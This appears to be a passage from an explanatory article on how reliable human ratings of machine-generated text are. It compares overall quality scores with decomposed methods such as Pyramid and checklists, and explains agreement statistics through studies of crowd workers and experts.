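# How reliable are overall quality ratings of generated text, compared with scores built from many small judgments?

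## The two ways of judging a text, and what reliability means

In human evaluation of generated text, people read what a machine has written and judge how good it is. Researchers use it to decide which of several summarization, translation or question-answering systems is best, and to check their automatic measures. The judges may be trained assessors, professional translators or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, usually without special training. Some studies now use a language model, called an LLM judge, instead of people.

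Researchers can collect such judgments in two broad ways. They can ask a judge to read the whole text and give one verdict, such as a score from 1 to 5 or a vote for the better of two texts. Or they can ask the judge many narrow questions, most of them yes-or-no, and add up the answers into a score. In *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation*, Shapira, Gabay and colleagues (2019) argued for narrow questions because they considered a single global verdict far more subjective than a score built from many local decisions. Others defend overall verdicts if there are enough of them, or think that a study's design matters more than the kind of question used.

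### One summary, judged twice

Take an invented news article about a town that is closing a bridge. According to the article, the council voted on Tuesday to shut the bridge for eight months from May, the repairs will cost $2 million, traffic will go over the northern bypass, and local shopkeepers object. A system produces this summary:

> The town council voted on Tuesday to close the old bridge for repairs. Work will start in May and cost $2 million. Drivers can take the northern bypass. Local shopkeepers support the plan.

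One judge gives the summary a 4 on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), because it is short and clear and includes the main news. Another gives it a 2, because it reverses the shopkeepers' position. Both judges have read everything correctly, but they disagree about how much one bad error should count.

Now the same two judges get six questions.

| Can a reader learn from the summary... | Answer |
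|---|---|
| that the council voted to close the bridge? | yes |
| when the work starts? | yes |
| how long the bridge will stay closed? | no |
| what the repairs cost? | yes |
| which way traffic will go? | yes |
| what the shopkeepers really think? | no |

Four of the six answers are yes, so the summary gets 4/6, or 0.67. This is a decomposed score, and the two judges would probably both arrive at it. They still disagree about how much the error over the shopkeepers matters, but whoever wrote the list settled that in advance by giving a reversed position the same weight as a missing duration. No question covers whether the summary reads well.

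### The main protocols

An overall rating is one score for a whole text, usually from 1 to 5 (a Likert-type scale). Translation researchers often use 0 to 100 instead and call this Direct Assessment. A system's score is the average rating of all the texts it wrote. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) describes how the rating method has changed at WMT, the yearly machine translation evaluation. WMT began in 2006 with separate scores for adequacy (whether the translation keeps the meaning) and fluency. In 2008 it switched to having judges rank translations against each other, and in 2017 it returned to scores, this time from 0 to 100.

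Responsiveness is an overall rating of how well a summary meets a stated need for information. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) introduced it in 2003 in its summarization evaluations, the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC). *Overview of DUC 2006* (Dang, 2006) describes the two versions in use by 2006, both on a five-point scale. For content responsiveness, assessors considered only how much useful information the summary held. For overall responsiveness, they also considered readability, and NIST told them to give their "gut" reaction. Many found it easier to ask themselves how much they would pay for the summary.

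In a pairwise vote, the judge sees two texts written for the same input and picks the better one, and the system with more votes over all the inputs wins. Summarization researchers and public chatbot leaderboards use this method. The judge doesn't have to decide what a 3 means on a rating scale. However, the votes give no absolute score, and with three or more systems they can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

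A content unit is a short statement of one fact, taken from a reference summary that a person has written to serve as the standard. The judge looks for that fact in the summary under evaluation. In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, Nenkova and Passonneau (2004) base their Pyramid method on a weighted count of these units, each no bigger than a clause. Four reference summaries contained the unit "two Libyans were officially accused of the Lockerbie bombing" in four different wordings, so the judge has to recognize the same meaning in different words.

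A checklist is a list of yes-or-no criteria that a text should meet, like the six questions about the bridge. The criteria can come from the user's request as well as from a reference text, and they can cover form, such as whether an answer stays under 200 words. Because a checklist can be based on the request alone, it is useful for open-ended answers from language models, which often have no reference text. A rubric is similar but may contain graded scales.

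Translation researchers often count errors instead of facts. The judge highlights each stretch of the translation that contains an error, called an error span, and labels it major or minor. In the most thorough version, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), trained experts also put each error in a category such as grammar or mistranslation. A formula then calculates the score, so the experts never assign one themselves. A common formula takes off 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor error, so a passage with one major and two minor errors gets −7. Because this total isn't divided by the passage's length, a long passage can lose more points than a short one of the same quality.

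The two ways of judging can also be combined, so that small judgments guide an overall rating. In Error Span Annotation, proposed by Kocmi and colleagues, the judge marks error spans and their severity, then scores the passage from 0 to 100 with the marks still in view. WMT (2026) announced a contrastive variant of this protocol for its latest round.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

A claim that some set of judgments is reliable may concern any of four things.

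The most familiar kind of reliability is agreement between judges, or inter-annotator agreement. Different people judge the same texts, and researchers measure how closely their judgments match. It has several other names, including inter-rater reliability, inter-rater concordance and inter-observer reliability, all of which appear in the survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020).

Judges can also differ from themselves, scoring the same text differently on different occasions. One way to test a judge's self-consistency is to have them score the same summary again two weeks later, without seeing their earlier score. Close agreement with other judges requires self-consistency but isn't guaranteed by it, since a judge can give the same scores every time and still disagree with everyone else. *NaijaS2ST* (2026), a benchmark for speech translation between English and Nigerian languages, reports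 self-consistency and the variance between judges separately.

Repeatability is how little each system's score changes when researchers run the whole study again with new judges. Shapira and colleagues did this for some of their systems and calculated the average percentage change in a system's score. A study can be repeatable even if its judges don't agree much. If half of all readers like terse summaries and the other half dislike them, judges will often contradict one another, but two panels of several hundred judges from the same population will still produce nearly the same averages.

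Finally, reliability can mean that the system ranking is stable, so that a second run puts the systems in the same order. A harsher second panel might take half a point off every system, which changes all the scores but not the ranking. Two systems with nearly equal scores might swap places even though their scores hardly change. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) measures this stability by comparing two runs of the same study design. If the first run found a statistically significant difference between two systems, the second run must put them in the same order, though the difference need not be significant again. One reversed pair makes the whole comparison fail. The stable ranking probability is the share of comparisons that succeed, with each run taking its turn as the first.

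### Validity

A score can be reliable in all four senses and still fail to measure quality. Suppose judges counted the words in each summary and called the count its quality. They would agree almost perfectly with themselves and with each other, and a second study would produce the same scores and the same ranking, but nobody could use the scores to find out which summary was good. The bridge questions have a milder form of this problem, because every judge would give full marks to a summary that contained all six facts in jumbled, broken sentences.

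Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, call reliability a prerequisite for demonstrating validity. If judges are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the material. But good agreement does not ensure validity, because two judges may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Riley and colleagues similarly warn that a method that makes a ranking more stable might also move it further from the true ranking.

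The prerequisite argument is strongest for questions that have a right answer, such as "what do the repairs cost?" It's less clear that "how good is this summary?" has one. Judges may disagree about a summary partly because readers want different things, and a study that trains its judges to agree would lose that information. *Evaluation of Text Generation* includes a version of this objection, that language is so rich and varied that the highest possible agreement may be the wrong aim.

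### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of items on which two judges give the same answer. Chance agreement makes this percentage higher on scales with fewer options. Two judges who answer at random, using every option equally often, will agree half the time on a yes-or-no question and a fifth of the time on a 1-to-5 scale. Raw percentages from the two kinds of study are therefore not comparable.

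Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. The numerator is the judges' agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have agreed beyond chance. Pₑ is the sum, across all options, of the rate at which one judge uses an option times the rate at which the other judge uses it.

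Suppose two judges answer the six bridge questions, or six like them, for each of ten summaries. That makes 60 answers per judge.

| | Judge B: yes | Judge B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: yes | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Judge A: no | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 60 |

The two judges agree on 24 + 24 = 48 of the 60 answers, so Pₒ = 48/60 = 0.8. Each judge says yes half of the time, so by chance both would say yes on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the questions and both would say no on another 0.25, which gives Pₑ = 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, which means the judges reached 60% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

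Whether 0.6 is good is a matter of convention. Many papers call values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 without evidence for where the lines should fall. Under another convention, which goes back to Klaus Krippendorff, only values above about 0.67 are acceptable. Papers with three or more judges often report a coefficient by Joseph Fleiss that measures agreement between pairs of judges and defines chance agreement slightly differently. Many of these papers call it kappa, as Artstein and Poesio complain.

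Randolph's kappa uses the same formula but calculates chance agreement differently. *AI2D-RST* (2019), a collection of annotated school science diagrams, reports it next to Fleiss's version and explains that Randolph's assumes guessing judges would use all the options equally often. For yes-or-no questions, Pₑ is therefore 0.5 whatever the judges answer. On the balanced table above, the result is again 0.6. The two values differ when nearly all the answers are the same, in which case ordinary kappa can be low even though the judges almost always agree. A weakness of Randolph's version is that options nobody picks raise its value.

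Krippendorff's alpha takes into account how far apart two answers are, whereas basic kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as just as much of a disagreement as a 1 against a 5. With alpha, the researcher chooses a distance between every two answers. For numerical scores this is commonly the squared difference, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. Alpha then compares the average distance between judges who saw the same text with the average distance between answers from the whole study. It works for any number of judges and can be calculated when answers are missing, which is useful in crowd work, where few workers see every text. But the same answers yield different alphas under different distances, so an alpha means little unless the reader knows which distance the researchers chose.

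Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings of the same systems agree. It is the number of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four systems make six pairs, so if two rankings of them differ only in the order of two neighbours, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1.

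### Single texts and system averages

Researchers can calculate agreement at the item level, from judgments of single texts, or at the system level, from averages over all of a system's texts. Agreement can be poor at the item level while the averages hardly change, because differences between individual judgments can cancel out when averaged.

Suppose system B is better than system A by 0.4 points on a five-point scale, on every input. Suppose also that each rating contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that these errors are independent and follow a bell curve. On a single input, the error in the difference between the two ratings then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, much larger than the 0.4-point difference in quality. A judge will rate B's text higher only about 61 times in 100. Two judges will pick the same winner about 52 times in 100. This is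 exactly the agreement expected by chance between two people who each favour B 61% of the time, so kappa is zero.

If one judge rates both systems on 100 inputs, averaging divides the error by 10, the square root of 100. The difference between the two averages then has an error of 0.14 points, and B comes out ahead in more than 99% of studies. The ranking is close to certain even though the judges agree about single texts no more than they would by chance.

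How reassuring this is depends on what the scores are for. The averages are all a laboratory needs to choose between A and B, but they don't help an editor decide whether to publish a particular summary.

The calculation also depends heavily on the judges' errors being independent. Collecting more ratings does not shrink errors that the judges share. If most judges like long summaries and B produces long ones, B keeps that advantage however many texts they read, and a second panel with the same taste will repeat the error. Differences between judges can also remain after averaging. If a lenient judge happens to receive mostly B's texts, as can easily happen when crowd workers take whatever task comes next, B's average rises regardless of the quality of its texts.

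## Why overall ratings from crowd workers vary

Researchers turned to crowd workers because expert judgment is slow. Gillick and Liu (2010), in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, estimated that one expert would need 17.5 hours to compare two news summarization systems on 30 topics, spending 25 minutes per topic reading the source articles and 5 minutes on each summary. They tried to reproduce the experts' ranking with Mechanical Turk workers, who were paid seven cents a summary. The workers disagreed widely with one another and ranked the wrong system first.

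### Gillick and Liu's experiment

The summaries came from the 2009 Text Analysis Conference (TAC), which had replaced DUC as NIST's summarization evaluation. TAC had 44 topics, each with ten news articles and a description of what the reader wanted to know. Every system produced a 100-word summary for each topic. Eight experts had scored the summaries from 1 to 10 for overall quality and for linguistic quality, with one expert per summary.

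Gillick and Liu chose eight systems spanning the range of expert ratings and had two workers rate each summary on the same 10-point scale. The 704 ratings cost $55. Workers read the topic and two reference summaries, but not the news articles, then scored the new summary for overall quality, linguistic quality and information content. Each worker rated just over five summaries on average, so most never saw all eight systems.

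An earlier version of the task asked workers to compare two summaries directly. Gillick and Liu dropped it partly because the answers were often inconsistent. A single worker would prefer summary y to x and z to y, but then x to z. Combining the votes of several people can produce such a cycle even when each person is consistent, but here the cycle came from one worker's answers.

In the final version, two workers who rated the same summary for overall quality differed by 2.4 points on average, while random ratings from 1 to 10 would differ by 3.3. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) used a five-point scale with every point described in words, and its two raters differed by 0.82 points on average. Random ratings on that scale would differ by 1.6.

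The experts can't be compared with the workers in this way, because no two of them scored the same summary. But some of the 4,576 summaries submitted to TAC were word-for-word identical, which gave Gillick and Liu 226 pairs in which the same expert had scored both copies. Even the experts gave both copies the same overall score in only 119 pairs. The scores were one point apart in 92 pairs and two points apart in 15. On linguistic quality, seven pairs had scores three points apart.

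Gillick and Liu also calculated how much of the variation in overall scores they could predict from the judge alone, the topic alone or the system alone.

| Share of variance explained by | Experts | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Topic | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| System | 0.13 | 0.05 |

On these figures, knowing which worker gave a score is almost nine times as informative as knowing which system wrote the summary. Each number in the table comes from a separate regression, so the columns don't add up to a total. A single expert judged all the summaries on each topic, so the experts' 0.40 for topics already includes their 0.28 for judges.

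The workers' 0.44 is also inflated. If every worker had rated just one summary, knowing the worker would predict every score perfectly, even if the scores were random. About 135 workers gave the 704 ratings, and Gillick and Liu removed duplicate ratings before this calculation, so purely random scores would produce a figure of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 for workers, compared with 0.02 for the eight experts. The 0.44 is therefore weak evidence that workers differ in strictness more than experts do. The figures for systems don't have this problem, and they show that the workers' scores contained less information about which system was better than the experts' did.

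The rankings differed mainly over one system.

| System | Experts: overall | Experts: linguistic | Workers: overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.16 | 5.64 | 7.03 |
| B | 4.84 | 5.27 | 6.78 |
| C | 4.50 | 4.93 | 6.51 |
| D | 4.20 | 4.09 | 6.15 |
| E | 3.91 | 4.70 | 6.19 |
| F (opening sentences) | 3.64 | 6.70 | 7.06 |
| G | 3.57 | 3.43 | 5.82 |
| H | 3.20 | 5.23 | 5.75 |

System F is a baseline that copies the opening sentences of the most recent article until it reaches 100 words. The experts ranked it sixth for overall quality and the workers ranked it first. The workers scored it only 0.03 points above system A, which is not a statistically significant difference, but it should have been far behind. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.57. Without F it rises to 0.90, because the rankings then differ only in the order of D and E.

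Gillick and Liu concluded that workers were unlikely to reproduce the experts' ranking even with more ratings per summary. With two ratings per summary, the workers came close for seven of the eight systems. The exception matters because it is F, a baseline whose prose is much better than its content. A journalist wrote its sentences, which follow on from one another, so the experts also gave it the top linguistic score. A study that ranks such a baseline first could lead a laboratory to discard a better system.

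Expertise may not be the whole explanation. The workers had only two reference summaries to tell them what a good summary should contain, and *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) notes that the effect of reference summaries on human judgments is poorly understood.

### The same stories on different days

In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) ran one rating task three times, on different days and with new workers each time, whereas Gillick and Liu ran their study once. Three workers rated each of 200 short stories, which Reddit users had written in response to prompts, from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. Each score covered one quality of the whole story rather than its overall quality. The task was otherwise typical, since a five-point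 scale with labels only at the ends was the most common design in the 45 papers that Karpinska and colleagues had surveyed.

Other workers rated stories by GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose fiction often stopped making sense. Another group rated a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt, shown side by side. Three English teachers rated all the human stories and, a week later, all the GPT-2 stories.

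| Average score | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, human stories, day 1 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 3.71 | 3.37 |
| Workers, human stories, day 2 | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.71 | 3.73 |
| Workers, human stories, day 3 | 3.98 | 4.05 | 3.46 | 3.42 |
| Workers, GPT-2 stories alone | 3.94 | 3.82 | 3.44 | 3.42 |
| Workers, human stories side by side | 3.83 | 3.83 | 3.49 | 3.48 |
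| Workers, GPT-2 stories side by side | 3.82 | 3.39 | 2.70 | 2.99 |
| Teachers, human stories | 4.50 | 4.38 | 3.82 | 3.69 |
| Teachers, GPT-2 stories | 4.56 | 3.73 | 2.54 | 2.96 |

The human stories' ratings changed only slightly between days, but enough to change how GPT-2 compared with them. GPT-2's stories scored 3.44 for relevance, clearly below the human stories' score on day 1 (3.71) but about equal to their score on day 3 (3.46). For likability, GPT-2 scored slightly above the human stories' day 1 rating and well below their day 2 rating.

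Showing workers the stories side by side removed this ambiguity. They rated human stories 0.44 points higher than GPT-2's on coherence and 0.79 higher on relevance, mostly because they gave GPT-2 lower scores than before. The teachers, who never saw the stories together, found even larger gaps, which suggests that the side-by-side display did not lead workers to exaggerate the difference.

Individual workers still hardly agreed. Krippendorff's alpha for the GPT-2 stories was 0.04 on coherence and 0.06 on relevance, close to chance, even though the average ratings now separated the two kinds of story. The teachers agreed somewhat more, with an alpha of 0.54 on the relevance of GPT-2's stories, but only 0.17 on coherence and slightly below zero on likability.

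### Crowd and expert scores in SummEval

*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), a dataset that researchers often use to test automatic measures, has the widest gap between workers and experts. It contains ratings of summaries that 16 systems wrote for 100 news articles. Three experts who had written about summarization and five Mechanical Turk workers rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Both groups saw the source article and the same instructions.

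Agreement was higher among the workers than it was among the experts at first, with an alpha of 0.49 against 0.41. But the workers' average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. *HaRiM+* (2022) plotted the same data separately and also found no visible relation. Agreement within a group is therefore weak evidence that another group would give the same scores.

In general, the crowd workers' scores hardly distinguished between the four qualities. One summary in the dataset, about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, includes the garbled phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency, because its facts were right, and 1.7 for fluency, while the workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. Another summary of the same story had factual errors but was mostly fluent. The experts gave it 2.0 for consistency and 4.7 for fluency, while the workers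 gave it 3.4 for both.

The contrast may be smaller than it looks, for two reasons. First, after the initial round, the experts reviewed the cases in which their scores differed by more than two points, and they could see one another's scores as they did so. This raised their alpha to 0.71, but some of the rise may come from experts moving towards the group. Second, the experts gave most of the systems an average above 4.6 out of 5 for consistency. When nearly all the summaries get almost the same score, the workers' scores have little variation to correlate with.

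### What causes the variation

The best-documented cause is that some workers rush. Karpinska and colleagues estimated working time from the gaps between a worker's submissions, because Mechanical Turk's own timer keeps running while a worker has several tasks open. One worker's reported average was 360 seconds per story, but the estimated median was 13 seconds, about a quarter of the time the fastest teacher needed. Karpinska and colleagues then dropped every worker with a median under 40 seconds, which removed 42% of the ratings on average. On day 2, this raised the coherence score of the human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33, a bigger change than any between days.

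Gillick and Liu rejected nearly 30% of the submitted work because workers had finished in under 25 seconds, usually with a 10 in every box. Raising the pay from seven to ten cents led to more rejections, perhaps because it attracted people who wanted to earn money quickly. They measured the 2.4-point difference after removing the fastest work, so obvious rushing can't explain it.

Judges may also drift, becoming stricter, more lenient or less attentive as they go on. The evidence comes from a different task, sentiment labelling. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled texts in successive batches. Two of them increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, and agreement fell most steeply in the same late batches. Drift could plausibly affect experts who score hundreds of summaries, and it could explain why some identical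 pairs got different scores at TAC. It is less likely to explain the variation in crowd workers' ratings, because most crowd workers stop after a few texts.

Stopping early may itself make workers' ratings less reliable. In interviews with Karpinska and colleagues, the teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories before their ratings settled. Most Mechanical Turk workers in that study rated only one or two. If workers need as much practice as teachers, most crowd ratings come from people who haven't yet decided what a 3 means. This is a conjecture, because neither Karpinska and colleagues nor Gillick and Liu varied the number of texts per worker to see whether ratings improved.

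People also use the scale differently. In *Baby Bear*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) give the example of one reviewer who gives five stars to anything "not bad" and another who saves them for products that exceed expectations. The average scores given by Gillick and Liu's workers ranged from 1.0 to 9.5, while the experts' averages ranged from 3.0 to 6.1. Many of the workers' averages are based on only a few ratings, so their true range must be narrower.

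The side-by-side experiment is better evidence, because giving everyone the same point of comparison made the averages more informative even though the questions stayed the same. Some differences in strictness remain after discussion. Two of the teachers discussed 60 of their worst disagreements and settled 80% of them, but they still disagreed on the rest because one was stricter than the other. Training can make such differences very small. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that pairs of trained essay markers differed in average strictness by 0.7 to 1.0% of the score range.

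Judges may weigh content and readability differently, which would explain why Gillick and Liu's workers ranked the opening-sentences baseline first. Gillick and Liu suggest that readability either matters more to amateurs or is easier for them to notice. The second suggestion fits SummEval, whose workers marked the "camera camera camera" summary down for consistency, as if they had noticed a problem but not which quality it affected.

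Pham, Manakhimova and colleagues (2026) also found that readers of German summaries don't clearly separate different qualities. In *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text*, crowd workers rated summaries on about 20 pairs of opposite adjectives. Ratings for "precise", "complete", "coherent" and "logical" rose and fell together, and a single factor combining these qualities explained 54% of the variance in the final set of eight pairs.

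The baseline's rank shows only that workers and experts differ as groups, which doesn't prove that individual workers disagree because they have different priorities. More direct evidence comes from *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), in which seven readers compared pairs of stories. Their written comments on several pairs they disagreed about show that they applied different standards.

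Finally, the question "how good is this text?" doesn't define "good". Even narrower questions can be unclear. The teachers disagreed about whether slang that suited a story should count as bad grammar, and Gillick and Liu had to rewrite their instructions several times to make clear that a good summary must convey the information in the references. Better definitions should help, but none of these studies tested this by giving the same judges both a vague question and a precise one.

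Annotators can disagree even when their instructions are precise. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 Korean annotators scored models' answers from 1 to 5 after half an hour of training, using a rubric and a reference answer worth a 5. Two annotators gave the same answer the same score only 52.2% of the time, and their scores differed by more than two points in 17.1% of cases.

### Can a careful design fix this?

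Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2020), in *Best Practices for Crowd-based Evaluation of German Summarization*, argued that the earlier crowd studies had used too few workers and screened them too loosely. They had workers rate 50 summaries of posts from a telecom company's customer forum. The workers first passed a German test and a short test on obviously good and bad summaries, and the researchers discarded any task finished in under 90 seconds. Each summary was rated by 24 workers. Because 46 people took part, each rated about 26 summaries on average, five times as many as Gillick and Liu's workers.

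The average crowd score for a summary's overall quality correlated at 0.73 with the average score of two experts, who were master's students in linguistics. The correlation was 0.83 for structure and coherence, and 0.46 for how useful the original forum posts were. The typical overall scores of the two groups did not differ significantly. Seven workers per summary were enough for overall quality, because further ratings brought the crowd scores little closer to the experts' scores. Correlations were mostly higher for short summaries and easy-to-read forum posts.

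In a second paper, *Reliability of human evaluation for text summarization*, Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2021) examined whether such results repeat. They compared ratings from an earlier run, in which three workers had rated each summary, with ratings from three of the 24 workers in the later run. The correlation ranged from 0.2 to 0.75, depending on the quality being rated and which three workers were chosen. When they split the 24 workers into two random groups of twelve, the groups' overall scores correlated at 0.87 on average. If the workers' errors are independent, this implies a correlation of only about 0.37 between two single workers. Careful screening had not made individual workers agree closely, and the averages were stable mainly because each included enough workers.

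These results answer part of the earlier criticism. But both workers and experts rated overall quality before they saw the customer's question or the forum posts, so a fluent summary that left out the answer could have scored well with both groups. The study therefore didn't test whether workers notice missing content when they give an overall rating, which Gillick and Liu's workers seem to have failed to do. When workers could see the posts and judged how much of the information a summary had kept, their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with the experts' ratings.

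The choice of summaries probably helped too. Iskender and colleagues picked five from each of ten quality levels, from very bad to very good, and judges agree more easily on a ranking when the texts differ that much. Other crowd workers had made these summaries by copying sentences from the forum. On 27 machine-made summaries, the correlations between crowd and expert ratings were 0.12 lower on average, although the drop was statistically significant for only one of the qualities rated.

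The experts also disagreed with one another at first. Before they discussed their scores, their kappa for overall quality was 0.23 on the human-made summaries and slightly below zero on the machine-made ones. After discussion, it rose to 0.64 and 0.72, respectively. In a supervised laboratory, 71 people rated the same 50 human-made summaries, and their ratings were closer to the crowd's than to the experts'. This suggests that once researchers have screened out careless workers, the remaining gap between crowd and expert ratings has more to do with expertise than with working online.

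Some recent studies apply quality controls while workers are still rating. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) repeated 5% of the texts to check self-consistency, sent reminders of the instructions whenever alpha fell below 0.70, and excluded workers whose scores had a correlation below 0.60 with the other workers' scores. The researchers calculated the published agreement after these exclusions, so it is partly a result of them. The correlation threshold would exclude workers with unusual but sensible priorities as well as careless ones.

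Changing the length of the scale has much less effect. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students scored the same 150 items, including summaries, chatbot answers and toxic sentences, from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The reliability of the twelve students' average, where 1 is perfect, was 0.957, 0.941 and 0.953. For a single student, the equivalent figures are about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.63. Scores from 0 to 10 were slightly less reliable, but the difference is too small to account for Gillick and Liu's results.

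Han and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers rate how positive product reviews were. A seven-point scale and a slider each had a reliability of 0.74 for a single worker, while a blank line on which workers clicked a position reached only 0.64. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, reviewed older research on human raters and found no consensus on whether more points on a scale help.

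The choice of scale can change the scores. Jo and colleagues describe a survey experiment in which people avoided the lower half of a scale more when it ran from −5 to +5 than when it ran from 0 to 10, even though the end labels were the same. Their own tests used LLM judges to rate sentiment, toxicity and political leaning. Changing one feature of the scale, such as its length or whether it had negative numbers, shifted a text's score by about a tenth of the range on average and put about 20% of texts in a different category.

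## The case for adding up small judgments

Screening the workers and changing the scale both leave the judge with the same question, "how good is this text?" Supporters of decomposed scores want to replace that question with smaller ones. A judge who is asked whether the bridge summary gives the cost of the repairs only has to read the summary, without deciding how much each fact or error should count. They argue that judges will differ less when a question leaves less to interpret, and that the sum of their answers will change less from one panel to the next.

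Qin, Song and colleagues (2024), who argue for checklists in *INFOBENCH*, think judges find it especially hard to agree on answers that do only part of what the user asked. With a checklist, judges don't have to decide whether such an answer deserves a 2 or a 4. They answer yes to some questions and no to others, and these add up to a middling score.

Whoever writes the list of small judgments still has to decide what counts toward quality, and may choose badly. But the same choices then apply to every judge and system. Methods differ mainly in who writes the list and what they base it on.

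### Letting several writers set the weights

Small judgments were already in use when Nenkova and Passonneau proposed the Pyramid method. At DUC 2003, software split one reference summary into clause-sized units, and an assessor estimated how much of each unit's meaning the new summary expressed, in steps of 20% from 0 to 100. Nenkova and Passonneau considered the scores unreliable. Summaries written by people could score as low as 0.1 and machine summaries as high as 0.5. In an earlier study of this kind of estimate, people agreed with their own previous answer only 82% of the time. Splitting the text into units did not make the scores reliable, because each unit still needed a graded estimate and the scores depended on one person's reference summary.

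The Pyramid method uses several reference summaries. An annotator marks every place where they state the same fact. Each fact becomes a content unit, and its weight is the number of references that contain it. In four references on the Lockerbie bombing, all four said that two Libyans were accused (weight 4), and three gave the year of the indictment (weight 3). Four 100-word summaries usually yield between 34 and 40 units. A few have the top weight and many have a weight of 1, which gives the method its name. Annotators don't have to judge how important a fact is, because the weights come from what the summary writers chose to include.

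The score compares the summary with the best one possible at the same length, counted in content units:

P = D / Max

D is the total weight of the units in the summary. Max is the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of units, found by taking units from the top of the pyramid down. A fact that appears in none of the references has zero weight but still counts towards the number of units.

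Suppose four people had summarized the article about the bridge, with this result:

| Content unit | Weight | In the system's summary? |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted to close the bridge for repairs | 4 | yes |
| The closure will last eight months | 4 | no |
| Work starts in May | 3 | yes |
| The repairs cost $2 million | 3 | yes |
| Shopkeepers object | 3 | no |
| Traffic will use the northern bypass | 2 | yes |
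| The vote was on Tuesday | 1 | yes |

The weights of the units in the summary add up to 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 13. The summary also includes the false claim that the shopkeepers support the plan. This claim appears in no reference, so it adds a sixth unit but no weight. The six highest-weighted units would total 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 19, so the score is 13/19, or 0.68. Without the false claim, the maximum for five units would be 17 and the score would be 0.76. A true but trivial detail in its place would have lowered the score by the same amount, because the method measures whether a summary selects the right content and has no separate penalty for errors.

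To test the method, Nenkova and Passonneau each built a pyramid from the same four summaries about Philippine Airlines. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.81, which shows that two people can find the same units, although these two had invented the method. The differences between their pyramids had little effect on the scores. One summary scored 0.82 with one pyramid and 0.74 with the other, but the other three differed by at most 0.03, and the order of the four stayed the same.

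The choice of reference writers mattered more. With a single reference, a summary's score could vary by as much as 0.5 depending on who had written the reference. Nenkova and Passonneau took pairs of human summaries on three topics and checked whether pyramids built from fewer references led to the same conclusion as a pyramid built from nine. With one reference, the conclusion was wrong 35% of the time, usually because it missed a real difference or found one that wasn't there. The error rate fell to 14% with four references and 10% with five. A single reference reversed the order of 8% of the pairs that really differed, while four reversed practically none. Nenkova and Passonneau recommended using four or five references.

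These error rates are for single summaries, and averages over many topics would be steadier. But they still limit the argument for small judgments, because even when judges agree perfectly about which facts a summary contains, its score can depend on who wrote the reference.

### Handing the work to crowd workers

Experts take a long time to build a pyramid. They extracted an average of 105 units per topic in the 2005 and 2006 DUC data. Shapira and colleagues simplified both stages so that Mechanical Turk workers could do them.

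Two workers read each reference summary, and each worker copied out eight short statements of fact. Software then removed duplicates and overlong sentences, leaving about 13 statements per reference, or 51 per topic from four references. Shapira and colleagues drew a sample of 32 from these. They didn't merge statements of the same fact from different references or give them weights, because crowd workers would find merging difficult. A fact that appears in several references has several chances of entering the sample and may enter it more than once, so random sampling has roughly the same effect as the weights in the original method.

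In the second stage, a worker saw a system's summary and 16 of the units, and judged whether a reader could infer each unit from the summary. Workers were told to ignore minor differences in content and not to use general knowledge. Five workers judged each unit. Shapira and colleagues excluded workers who disagreed with the others more than half the time, then took a majority vote on each unit, counting ties as "not present". The summary's score was the share of units present, and a system's score was its average over all topics.

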